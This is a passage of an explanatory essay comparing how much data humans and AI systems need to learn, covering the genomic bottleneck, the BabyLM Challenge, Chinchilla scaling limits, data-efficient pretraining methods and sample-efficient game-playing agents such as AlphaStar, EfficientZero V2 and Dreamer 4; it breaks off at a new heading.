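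The consistent positions of cortical areas are easy to explain without innate programs. The visual cortex is at the back of everyone's head because the fibres carrying signals from the eyes end there. When Sur's group sent those signals to another part of the cortex, a visual area began to form there.

Makin and Krakauer report that babies who suffer a stroke around birth often recover poorly and that most have lifelong disabilities. If every part of the cortex could learn every function, these babies should recover well, since the rest of the cortex has years to take over. Language is a partial exception. Some children whose left hemisphere was damaged speak normally, and scans show language activity in the matching areas of the right hemisphere. But those areas take part in language in other people too, so the children are relying more heavily on tissue that was already suited to language.

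An experiment on mice shows something similar on a small scale. After researchers destroyed the patch of cortex that serves one whisker, neighbouring neurons that had not responded to that whisker did not start to do so. Neurons that already responded to it could become more responsive, but only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on that one.

The damage shows that the parts of the cortex are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they learn by different rules. A region can learn only from the signals that reach it, and genes lay down most of the long-distance wiring before birth. One learning rule running on that fixed wiring would produce both the consistent positions and the poor recovery. Damage may also erase what a region has learned, as deleting weights would ruin a trained network, but that doesn't explain the babies' poor recovery,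 because they had learned very little.

### What fits in a genome

Defenders of current AI methods often say that people learn quickly because evolution served as their pretraining. In their view, a child inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel replies that the genome is too small. He gives its size as 3 GB, which counts each base pair as a byte. In fact there are only four possible pairs at each position, so each takes 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and

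3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 0.78 GB.

The correction strengthens his argument. He estimates that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up 10,000 GB, nearly 13,000 times as much as the genome. The genome also encodes the rest of the body, including the liver and the immune system.

Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the brain's connections would be several hundred thousand times too long for the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Instead of a list, the genes must contain rules for growing a brain, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type". A short rule of this kind can determine billions of connections.

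Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. A foal, for example, can stand within hours of birth, before it has had much chance to practise. To test the idea, he and his colleagues compressed the weights of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. The networks rebuilt from the compressed description performed nearly as well as the originals before any further training. So although the genome is too small to store a large network weight by weight, it could still encode any skill that has a short enough description.

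The genome's size alone does not rule out much more than this. A language model with a billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 0.5 GB and can write fluent English, so a genome has room for a modest trained model if it contains nothing else. The stronger objection to inherited skills is that many human tasks are too new. Writing is about five thousand years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until a few generations ago. People must inherit something more general for such tasks, such as a compact prior, a good architecture or a good learning rule.

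A compact prior may still save a learner a lot of data. Nielsen estimates how much information distinguishes a human brain from a chimpanzee's. The two genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits, and he assumes that half of that difference concerns the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, which would fit in 16 megabytes and which he compares to about 25 million words of English.

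Solomonoff's bound gives a sense of how much such an inheritance could help. Without those bits, the bound on an ideal predictor's total squared error would rise by about 0.35 × 125 million, or 43 million. That is a lot of error for a child to correct, but it is small compared with the tens of trillions of tokens that frontier models train on. The comparison is loose, because the bound does not determine how much data the errors would be spread over, and no real learner is close to ideal. Still, it suggests that the size of a prior does not explain the gap by itself, and that how people learn within a lifetime also matters.

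Patel's second reply doesn't depend on the size of the genome. Even if pretraining were only catching up with evolution, a pretrained model should then learn as quickly as an educated adult. But developers still need large amounts of expert material to teach a model each new skill, while an adult programmer can pick up a new language without that much instruction.

### Is the algorithm simple?

If so little information is enough to build a brain, the principles behind it might be simple enough for people to discover. Nielsen finds this encouraging. He calculates that a crude description of every connection in the brain would take about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times more than his 125 million. This ratio is exaggerated because it compares the whole brain with only the genetic difference between two species. With the whole genome instead, the ratio is about 11 million, which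 is still enormous.

Nielsen bets that the most interesting principles lie in the part of the genome that humans do not share with chimpanzees. He admits that they may lie in the shared part, in which case a human brain is a minor upgrade to a chimpanzee's. An engineer would then have much more to discover, because the shared part is about 24 times as long.

Genome size also calls for caution because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, as with the reference machine in Solomonoff induction. A genome is a program for a living cell, which already contains the chemistry that turns genes into tissue. The same design written for a computer could be longer if it had to imitate that chemistry, or much shorter if most of the genetic detail concerns growing and feeding cells.

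Nielsen does not expect anyone to find a program for intelligence that is a thousand lines or shorter. At 40 characters a line, such a program would be about 320,000 bits, or 1/400 of his estimate for the difference between human and chimpanzee brains. So the genome argument puts a rough upper limit on the design's complexity, but the design could still be anything from a few elegant ideas to a very large software project.

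### What evolution taught the brain to want

A genome can also influence learning by specifying the brain's goals. A loss function scores a learner's errors, and a reward function scores its results. The learning algorithm changes the learner to improve these scores. Patel suggests that evolution found good loss functions and good hyperparameters (the settings of a learning procedure). He reports that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, considers the loss functions more important.

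Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording had proposed a version of this in 2016, in which the brain trains different regions on different loss functions and changes these functions as the animal grows up. A language model, in contrast, spends most of its training on one loss function, which measures how well it predicts the next token.

A simple innate preference could save a lot of data. For example, newborn babies look longer at patterns that resemble a face, such as two dark spots above a third. The genome needs only a short description to specify a circuit that detects such patterns, and it does not have to encode any particular face. The circuit keeps turning the baby's eyes towards people, and the rest of the visual system can then learn to tell them apart. Cannell gives a similar account of taste, in which infants start with basic taste detectors and simple likes and dislikes, and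 experience refines these until some adults enjoy coffee and beer.

Marblestone builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a part that steers it, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He points out that the steering part appears to contain more types of cells. That would make sense if evolution had built many special-purpose reward circuits there and a more uniform learner in the cortex. If so, the one-algorithm hypothesis and evolved modularity could both be partly right, about different parts of the brain.

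The evidence for this is indirect. Nobody has a list of the brain's loss functions, and nobody has shown that a network trained on them would learn as fast as a child. But if Marblestone is right, an engineer who discovered the cortex's learning rule would still be missing much of what makes children learn quickly. A developer can easily reward a system for filing invoices correctly, but it is much harder to specify the curiosity and interest in other people that lead a child to gather the experience that makes invoices easy to understand years later.

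### Tasks that suit human learners

Age is one limit on the brain's generality. Hubel and Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. When they opened it, the kittens saw very badly with it, whereas closing an adult cat's eye had far less effect. Some kinds of learning are therefore possible only for a limited time, and what an adult can learn in a few weeks builds on earlier learning that the adult could no longer do from scratch.

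People also specialise, so what the brain demonstrates is a design that can learn any one of a great many tasks.

The tasks people learn are also biased toward what human brains learn easily. The psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in *Language as Shaped by the Brain* (2008) that languages have adapted to children at least as much as children have adapted to languages. Languages change much faster than genes do, so genes could not have kept up with the details of grammar. But children have to learn every language, and forms they find hard to learn tend to disappear. A child's first guess about a rule is often right because earlier children made the same guess and shaped the language accordingly.

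Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith watched this happen in the laboratory in 2008. They made up random names for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. A volunteer studied about half of the names and then had to name all 27 pictures. The next volunteer learned from those answers, mistakes included, and this continued for ten rounds. The language became easier to learn, although nobody set out to improve it. When the experimenters removed duplicate names between rounds, some languages developed separate word parts for colour, shape and movement. A learner then needed only nine parts to name all 27 pictures, including those they had never studied.

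People have also adapted other tasks to human abilities. Toolmakers fit handles to hands, and engineers design roads and traffic signs for human eyes and reaction times. Accountants use ledgers and categories that earlier clerks could follow. When a method was too hard to teach, people generally simplified it or gave it up. A clerk can therefore learn a job in a few weeks partly because other people made it easier to learn.

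The forum essay *Limits to Learning*, which draws on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, goes further and argues that individual people are narrow learners, and that nearly everything impressive about them comes from imitating what others discovered by trial and error. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of hunting, clothing and shelter. Roman numerals made arithmetic awkward, but for many generations no Roman replaced them with a better system. The essay concludes that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence, and that people are simply born imitators.

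The explorers and the Romans are good evidence that people find it hard to invent things, but not that they find it hard to learn, since a child can learn the decimal system that no Roman invented. The comparison with chimpanzees also fails. In the mid-twentieth century, a couple raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home and tried to teach her to talk, and she learned about four words. She had access to human culture but still could not absorb it. Part of the difference may be that humans have a strong drive to imitate, but that drive would then be part of the human learning system, and engineers would need to reproduce it.

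Some tasks have been adapted to people much more than others. Diseases and the weather have not been adapted to suit doctors or farmers, and people have learned about both mostly over centuries, by passing on what worked. Languages and office procedures have been heavily adapted to people, so a machine with different priors could need more data than a person to learn them, even if its learning algorithm were just as good. It could narrow that gap by first acquiring human priors, for example from human writing, but that would also take data.

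## Learning language from a child's share of words

Human writing could give a machine some human priors, but language models already train on far more of it than any person reads. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that comes to nearly 200 million words by age eighteen, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times what an eighteen-year-old has heard and read, and 200 trillion is a million times as much as the eighteen-year-old's total.

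Children speak fluently long before they are eighteen. A common estimate, probably too high, is that they have heard 100 million words by about age twelve. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) estimated that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, they would hear tens of millions by age twelve. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more text than children. Their figure is lower than Patel's partly because it comes from a 2023 contest, and training sets have grown since.

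All these ratios compare learners that end up with different knowledge. A frontier model is trained on text about medicine, tax law and chess openings in dozens of languages. If that text comes to 100 trillion tokens, it is as much language as 500,000 people take in by adulthood. The model also stores more facts than any person knows, so part of the extra data goes toward breadth. To find out how much data a model needs for language itself, researchers can train it on only as many words as a child encounters and test what it learns.

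### Training on 100 million words

Researchers from several universities have run this experiment as a yearly contest, the BabyLM Challenge, since 2023. In the main track, Strict, a team may train its model on at most 100 million words, and in Strict-Small on at most 10 million. The organisers supply a collection of text, just over half of which is children's stories and speech to children. The rest is mostly film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and conversation. Teams may also use their own text instead.

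At first, teams could train on the text as many times as they liked, and in 2024 those that used more computation tended to score higher. Since 2025, a model in the Strict track may see at most a billion words, counting repetitions, which is about ten passes through the text. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that children may replay some of what they hear in memory, but it is implausible that they repeat all of it hundreds of times. They set no direct limit on computation, because by some estimates a child's brain has more computation available than any entry uses.

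The tests cover several abilities. For grammar, the model sees two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and has to give the correct one a higher probability. Other tests concern everyday knowledge, keeping track of what is in which box, and understanding a passage. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these average scores on the language tasks:

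| | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained in the ordinary way | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT won the 2024 contest and served as a baseline in 2025. It learns by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Trained on 10 million words, it scored higher than the GPT-2 design trained on 100 million, so a better training method more than made up for having a tenth of the text. But progress has not been steady, since no entry in the 2025 Strict track beat it.

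The 2025 winner in Strict was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with many words missing. The winner in Strict-Small hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easy text before hard text, but changing the architecture or the training task worked better.

Some entries did about as well on the grammar test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. This is good evidence that known algorithms can learn most English grammar from a child's share of words. The entries scored below both the Llama model and people on a set of language-understanding tests. They stayed close to 50 per cent on everyday knowledge, the score expected from guessing.

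The small models also lack an ability that matters more for learning new tasks, which is learning from the prompt without further training. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace the tests that require further training with instructions in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text do not reliably learn this way. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the circuits needed for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times as much language as Patel's adult has taken in, yet a six-year-old can learn a new card game from a few rounds.

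The 2025 round also had a track in which a larger model could act as a teacher. In the winning entry, the student continued a story and the teacher scored the result. The rules counted the words the teacher produced but not the text it had learned from, so the student could benefit indirectly from trillions of words. Even so, Gul and colleagues report that no entry with a teacher outperformed the models in the Strict track.

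For the 2026 round, the organisers have added a track in which teams divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, reports that they announced an extra test, the English part of Global PIQA, shortly before the deadline. A separate Chinese contest drew 18 teams. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the winners of all three tracks used networks that read text in both directions, which fits GPT-BERT's success with predicting hidden words in English.

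### What children see and touch

Words are a small part of what reaches a child. A child who hears "cup" can usually see one and may be holding it. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun estimated that a child receives about 1.15 million gigabytes of visual data by the age of four, based on 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20,000 gigabytes, so the child would have received over fifty times as much data.

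LeCun's rate is probably too high. From measurements on guinea pigs, Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre rather than LeCun's 10 bytes. If the second eye adds only a fifth more data, because both eyes see nearly the same scene, a twelve-year-old has received about 300,000 gigabytes. A newer training set of 40 trillion tokens takes up 80,000 gigabytes. By this estimate, the child has still received nearly four times as much data as the model.

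Patel's count is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The choice of count matters because much of what the eye sends is repetitive. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a screen, whose eyes send millions of bits a second, nearly all of them predictable from the moment before.

People born blind are generally as intelligent as anyone else, as both Byrnes and Patel point out. This is a better test than any count of bits of whether people need little text because they have so much other data. Byrnes estimates from memory that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, so if that explanation were right, people born blind should need far more text or be much less capable.

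Both extend the argument to deafblind people, but it is weaker there. Neither cites a study, and Gwern notes that deaf and blind people often do worse on language tasks even when their general reasoning is normal. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind author, could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. Deafblind people also learn through touch and from people who make an effort to teach them. So the amount of sensory data does not explain why people need so little text, but some contact with the things words describe may still help a great deal.

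Attempts to give models sensory experience have not yet helped much. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a training set that pairs text with pictures. In 2024 and 2025, no entry trained on it beat the organisers' baselines, which scored lower on the language tasks than the best text-only models. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made picture encodings they supplied held the models back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling objects, so these results are only weak evidence against the value of sensory experience.

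Children can also choose what to learn about by asking questions and trying things out. In theory, a learner that asks for the information it lacks can learn from far fewer examples than one that doesn't choose its examples. Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children often watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random.

### Is predicting text the right measure?

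Researchers usually compare models by fixing the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, and measuring how much data each model needs to reach it. People are bad at predicting the next token. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's website objected that people would never get near the loss of a language model, and Gwern thinks that even GPT-2 predicts text better than a person can.

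OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. If Gwern is right that GPT-2 predicts text as well as a person, a model needs at most 50 times as much text as a person to reach that level, rather than 100,000 times. But GPT-2 does not match people at anything they use language for. It soon loses track of a conversation and could not do an accounts clerk's job.

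Loss weights every token equally. A clerk reading a memo gains nothing from guessing whether the next word is "big" or "large", but she needs to notice a wrong total. Gwern suggests that people predict the important words better than models do, which would explain how people can predict worse on average and still understand more. If so, comparing the two at equal loss makes models look more efficient than they are at learning what people learn.

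The same reader proposed comparing how well people and models learn an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt, and expected the models to do better. They might, but only after pretraining on trillions of tokens, so this would again compare an experienced learner with a beginner.

Another reader argued that ability need not track loss, and that somewhat lower loss might take a model past a threshold where it learns new tasks from far fewer examples. In-context learning appears in a similar way after a few billion tokens of training. Nobody knows whether there is another threshold at a lower loss than today's models reach, and the mere possibility is no reason to expect one.

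### Would a brain-sized network need less text?

The human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is little more than a convenient guess, the brain is 20 to 30 times larger than a frontier model, using Patel's figure of 5 trillion parameters. Larger networks need fewer tokens, so size might account for some of the gap between children and models.

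Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how much size helps in 2022, in work known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. They fitted this formula to the losses of several hundred language models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because text is not perfectly predictable. A, B, a and b are constants. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data.

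Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the network 1 per cent larger must use about 1 per cent less text. At the best split, the gain from this exchange equals the loss, so

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The second term is therefore b/a times the third, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the network grow without limit. The second term vanishes, and the data term can grow until it alone equals the old total. If D′ is the amount of text that is now enough,

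B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, and so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' published values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5. An infinitely large network would need about 8.5 times less text than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The published constants contain errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the formula's predictions. Their corrected exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the limit to about 7. The brain might be 20 times larger than the compute-optimal network, and a network of that size would need about a quarter of the text.

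The limit is higher for many models in use. Developers often train a small network on more text than is compute-optimal, because a small network takes less computation to run. If a network was trained on ten times the compute-optimal amount, an infinitely large one could match it with 1/29 of the text, according to the corrected formula. A 29-fold saving is still far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap, so if the formula holds, network size explains little of that gap.

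The scaling law is doubtful this far outside the range it was fitted to. Gwern objects that Hoffmann and colleagues sought the best use of a computing budget, not the least text a network could learn from. They trained one kind of Transformer on ordinary text, with settings chosen mostly by rule of thumb. Someone trying to save text would make many passes over it and guard more strongly against memorising. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on dividing a budget between network size and data, but does not show what happens when a network is thousands of times too large for its data.

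The formula also adds its size and data terms, so a larger network brings the same improvement however much text it was trained on. *Skaling* (2026) lets size and data interact. In one full set of training runs, its prediction error for networks larger than those used in the fit was about a third of Chinchilla's (0.47 against 1.48). For the cases furthest from the fit, the two errors were about equal (2.32 against 2.46). An infinite network is much further away than any of these, so the sevenfold limit follows from the fitted formula but does not prove what a differently trained network could do.

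### Getting more from the same text

Developers have had little reason to use less text while the web has supplied plenty of it. The simplest way to use less is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text lower the loss nearly as much as using new text for each pass. Four passes take four times the computation of one, whether the text is repeated or new.

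When comparing models with people, Byrnes would count every token a model processes, including repeated ones. Someone replaying a memory is hardly paying attention to anything else, so in his view the replay takes time in which the person could have learned something new. This is reasonable for explaining how brains learn, but for a developer who has run out of text, only the number of different tokens matters.

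*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how well a developer could train a language model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. The researchers combined repeated passes over the text, larger networks, stronger regularisation (pressure against memorising) and ensembles (groups of separately trained networks that predict together). At 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a human upbringing, they estimated that this combination needs 5.17 times less text than their baseline.

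That figure is a limit, extrapolated to ever larger networks and ensembles, so any real amount of computation would achieve less. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the computation of one to train and to run. The researchers reduced the computation needed for running by training a network one-eighth the size of the ensemble to imitate it, which kept 83 per cent of the benefit. When they continued training a model on mathematical text, the ordinary procedure needed 17.5 times as much of it as their methods did.

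A model can also generate some of its own training text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched a collection for pairs of documents on similar subjects and trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other. To do this well, the model has to work out what the two documents have in common, which ordinary training on one document at a time does not teach directly. The researchers then used this model to write new documents and mixed them into the training text.

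Yang and colleagues tested this on models of 3 and 6 billion parameters with up to a trillion training tokens. The method achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought. The final training run was no longer than that of a model that repeated its data, but the developer also has to run the search, train the model that writes the new documents and generate them all.

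Lee and colleagues (2026) needed hardly any extra computation. Before training a network on language, they trained it on cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule about each cell's neighbours. Each sequence followed a different random rule, and the network had to infer the rule to predict the next step. They measured how far a standard compression program could shrink each sequence and discarded those that were too simple or too chaotic.

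After about 160 million tokens of this, the network learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and its perplexity (roughly, the number of words it is choosing between) ended up to 6 per cent lower. Preparing the network with ten times as much web text instead helped less, so the method reduced both the text and the computation needed. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. This suggests that the network had learned a general way of finding rules in its input. A developer can therefore give a network a useful prior without using human writing, though the gain here was far less than tenfold.

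The savings from these methods probably overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. Even if the largest saving, 17.5-fold on mathematics, applied to all of pretraining, a 100,000-fold gap would shrink only to about 5,700-fold. BabyLM suggests that the gap for grammar is much smaller than that even without these methods. No one has measured how much they reduce the gap for the kinds of understanding that the small models lack.

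### A very large network trained hot

Gwern proposes that size could help much more if developers trained the network differently, though he calls the idea speculative. His essay is dated April 2024, but he published it in 2026. He would train a network of 10 to 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words, carefully chosen for variety, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises very high and falls again. The learning rate sets how far each batch of examples moves the weights, and a high one makes the network jump about instead of settling on the nearest solution.

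The idea builds on grokking, an effect that researchers have seen in small networks learning arithmetic. The network first memorises all its training problems and gets nearly every new one wrong. Much later, if training continues with a penalty on large weights, it begins to get new problems right, because it has found a general method that is simpler than a list of answers. Gwern thinks that today's language models mostly stop at memorising, and that a brain, with its enormous number of synapses, little data and poor memory for text, would be forced to find general methods.

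This would explain why people forget nearly everything they read yet generalise well, but it is an explanation after the fact. According to Gwern, there is essentially no research on language models of over 10 trillion parameters. Grokking takes a long time even on tiny problems, and nobody has shown that it happens across a whole language. Strong regularisation might give much smaller networks the same benefit. If so, the brain's size would explain little about why people generalise well.

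The Chinchilla formula predicts that the experiment would fail. With 133 million training tokens, or 100 million words, the corrected version predicts a loss of about 4.0 even for an infinitely large network, compared with 1.85 for a network of 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. Gwern answers that the formula describes a different kind of training, and that average loss also rewards memorising.

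Computation would not be the main obstacle. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on one pass over 100 million words takes about 8 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁷, more than 37,000 times as many. But the larger model's weights alone would fill 200,000 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, and its training steps would have to run in sequence, so adding chips would not speed them up much. Gwern expects the trial and error needed to find a working recipe to cost more than the final run.

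He suggests starting with arithmetic on small networks. A researcher would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, train networks of several sizes with many learning-rate schedules, and check whether any schedule makes performance on those problems improve faster with scale. A network trained this way could be worse on ordinary problems for most of the experiment, so anyone judging it by its average score would probably stop too early.

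## Learning video games in two hours

Experience is easier to measure in video games than in childhood, where nobody knows exactly how much language a child has heard, let alone how much she has learned by looking at things and handling them. An experimenter can count every move, run one learning algorithm on dozens of games, and give a person the same amount of practice for comparison.

Computers first overtook people at games by practising far more than people do. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest go players, four games to one. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games, though DeepMind had to train a new network for each.

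Before each move, AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to look ahead, and it trains its neural network to prefer the moves this search favours. As the network improves, AlphaZero needs to search less. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. A human player examines a few positions a second at most, and could not play AlphaZero's 40 million practice games in a lifetime.

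### AlphaStar's 13,000 years

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. At ten minutes each, these amount to about 18 years of play. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84 per cent of human players, and reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8 per cent.

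It needed the human games. In a simplified version of the experiment, an agent trained without them reached a rating of only 149, compared with 418 for the game's very easy built-in opponent and 0 for a player that does nothing.

Estimates of how long AlphaStar practised against itself range from the 13,300 years in the LessWrong essay to 60,000 years. Vinyals and colleagues do not state a total, but they give the numbers needed to work it out. Twelve agents trained at the same time for 44 days. Each processed about 50,000 steps a second but used every step twice, so 25,000 of them were new. A step covered 0.37 seconds of game time on average. The total is therefore

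12 × 25,000 × 0.37 × (44 × 86,400) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or a little over 13,000 years. Even if every step had been new, the total would be about 27,000 years, so 60,000 is too high.

A professional who played eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate a little over three years of play. The twelve agents together practised about 4,000 times as much. Each agent had about 1,100 years of practice, more than 300 times as much as the professional. Three of the twelve were meant to become strong all-round players, and the other nine were trained to find weaknesses in them.

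AlphaStar was model-free, meaning it learned which actions tend to win without learning to predict what the game would do next. Systems that make such predictions can learn from far less play.

### How a world model saves experience

A learner with a world model repeats four steps:

1. It plays for a while and records each situation, the action it took, the reward, and the situation that followed.
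2. It trains a network to predict the next situation *s′* and the reward *r* from the current situation *s* and action *a*. In symbols, it learns the probability *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*).
3. It feeds the network's predictions back into the network to imagine where a series of actions would lead, and learns to favour the series that turn out well.
4. It plays again with its improved behaviour, reaches new situations, and uses them to correct the network.

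*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that such an agent needs the real game only to build and improve its model, and can do its trial and error inside that model.

The imagined games are only as accurate as the model, and errors accumulate. If each predicted step has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a sequence of 5 steps is entirely right 90 per cent of the time, but one of 15 steps only 74 per cent. Programs therefore predict only a short way ahead and estimate how good the last predicted situation is.

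*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that picks several candidate actions before each move and uses its model to predict what would follow each one. It repeatedly drops the worse half and examines the rest more closely until one action is left. The program plays that action and also trains the network that proposes actions to suggest it sooner next time.

The program also uses its model to learn more from old recordings. Suppose that it once lost the ball in a bat-and-ball game because it was still a poor player. The recorded result makes the position look hopeless, although a better player would have saved the ball. The program returns to that position and searches again with its current skill. Each imagined continuation gives an estimate of the position's value,

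*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γ^(*H*−1) *r*_(*H*−1) + γ^*H* *V*(*s*_*H*),

where the *r*'s are the imagined rewards over *H* steps, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *V*(*s*_*H*) is the estimated value of the situation at the end. The program averages these estimates. Early in training, when the model is still unreliable, it relies on the rewards it really received.

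### Two hours of Atari

The usual test of learning games from little experience is Atari 100k, a set of 26 games for an old home console. A program may make 100,000 decisions in each game. Each decision lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second this is about 1 hour 51 minutes of play. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human player who sets the standard gets the same amount of practice. Researchers then convert scores to a common scale,

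(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

on which random play gets 0 and the human player gets 1.

EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The mean overstates its typical performance, because about half of it comes from Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix, where the program scored 7 to 14 times the human level. Although it began without any knowledge of the world, the program beat an adult with equal practice on 15 games and lost on the other 11. This human standard is well below what the best players can do, but the program still needed far less practice than AlphaStar, which took thousands of years.

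Some of its losses were very heavy:

| Game | Random play | Human player | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic and scores only when it reaches the other side. Pressing buttons at random almost never gets it there, so the program may never receive a reward to learn from. A person recognizes the chicken and the road, and so tries to cross without needing a reward first.

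On nine of the games, the human player beat every program that Wang and colleagues compared. The LessWrong essay points out that these games mostly require systematic exploration or long sequences of actions before a reward, while the programs win mainly at fast games with frequent rewards. A program can explore better if it also rewards itself for reaching situations it has not seen. DeepMind's Agent57 did this and beat the human standard on all 57 games of a larger Atari set, but it played for far longer than two hours.

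Since then, researchers have also fit more games into one network. They usually train a separate network for each of the 26 games, but *Mixture-of-World Models* reports a single model that plays them all at 1.10 times the human level, well below EfficientZero V2's mean. The model takes up about half as much storage as 26 separate models from an earlier system that performs about as well, so the gain is in size rather than learning speed.

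### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes closer than EfficientZero V2 to being one algorithm for many tasks. Researchers often adjust a learning algorithm's settings for each new problem, so a person does some of the learning. According to the LessWrong essay, DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and matched or beat specialised methods. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations or a planned series of lessons. To collect a diamond, a player has to gather materials, make a series of tools and dig, which takes thousands of decisions with few rewards on the way.

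Despite this breadth, DreamerV3 was not the fastest learner. Its median score on Atari 100k was 0.49. Wang and colleagues tested it and EfficientZero V2 on 66 tasks, and EfficientZero V2 did better on 50 of them.

Dreamer 4 (2025) found diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a video model on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including mouse movements and key presses, and the agent then practised only inside this model. It did much better than earlier agents that learned to imitate people from 100 times as much data. In another experiment, the model trained on all 2,500 hours of video but had the mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of them, and it still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. This could be useful outside games, because there is far more video of people doing things than records of their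 exact movements.

Dreamer 4 needed no practice in the real game, but it still needed a lot of data. Its 2,500 hours of recordings equal more than a year of full-time work, and they come from people who already had a lifetime of knowledge.

### Does imagined practice count?

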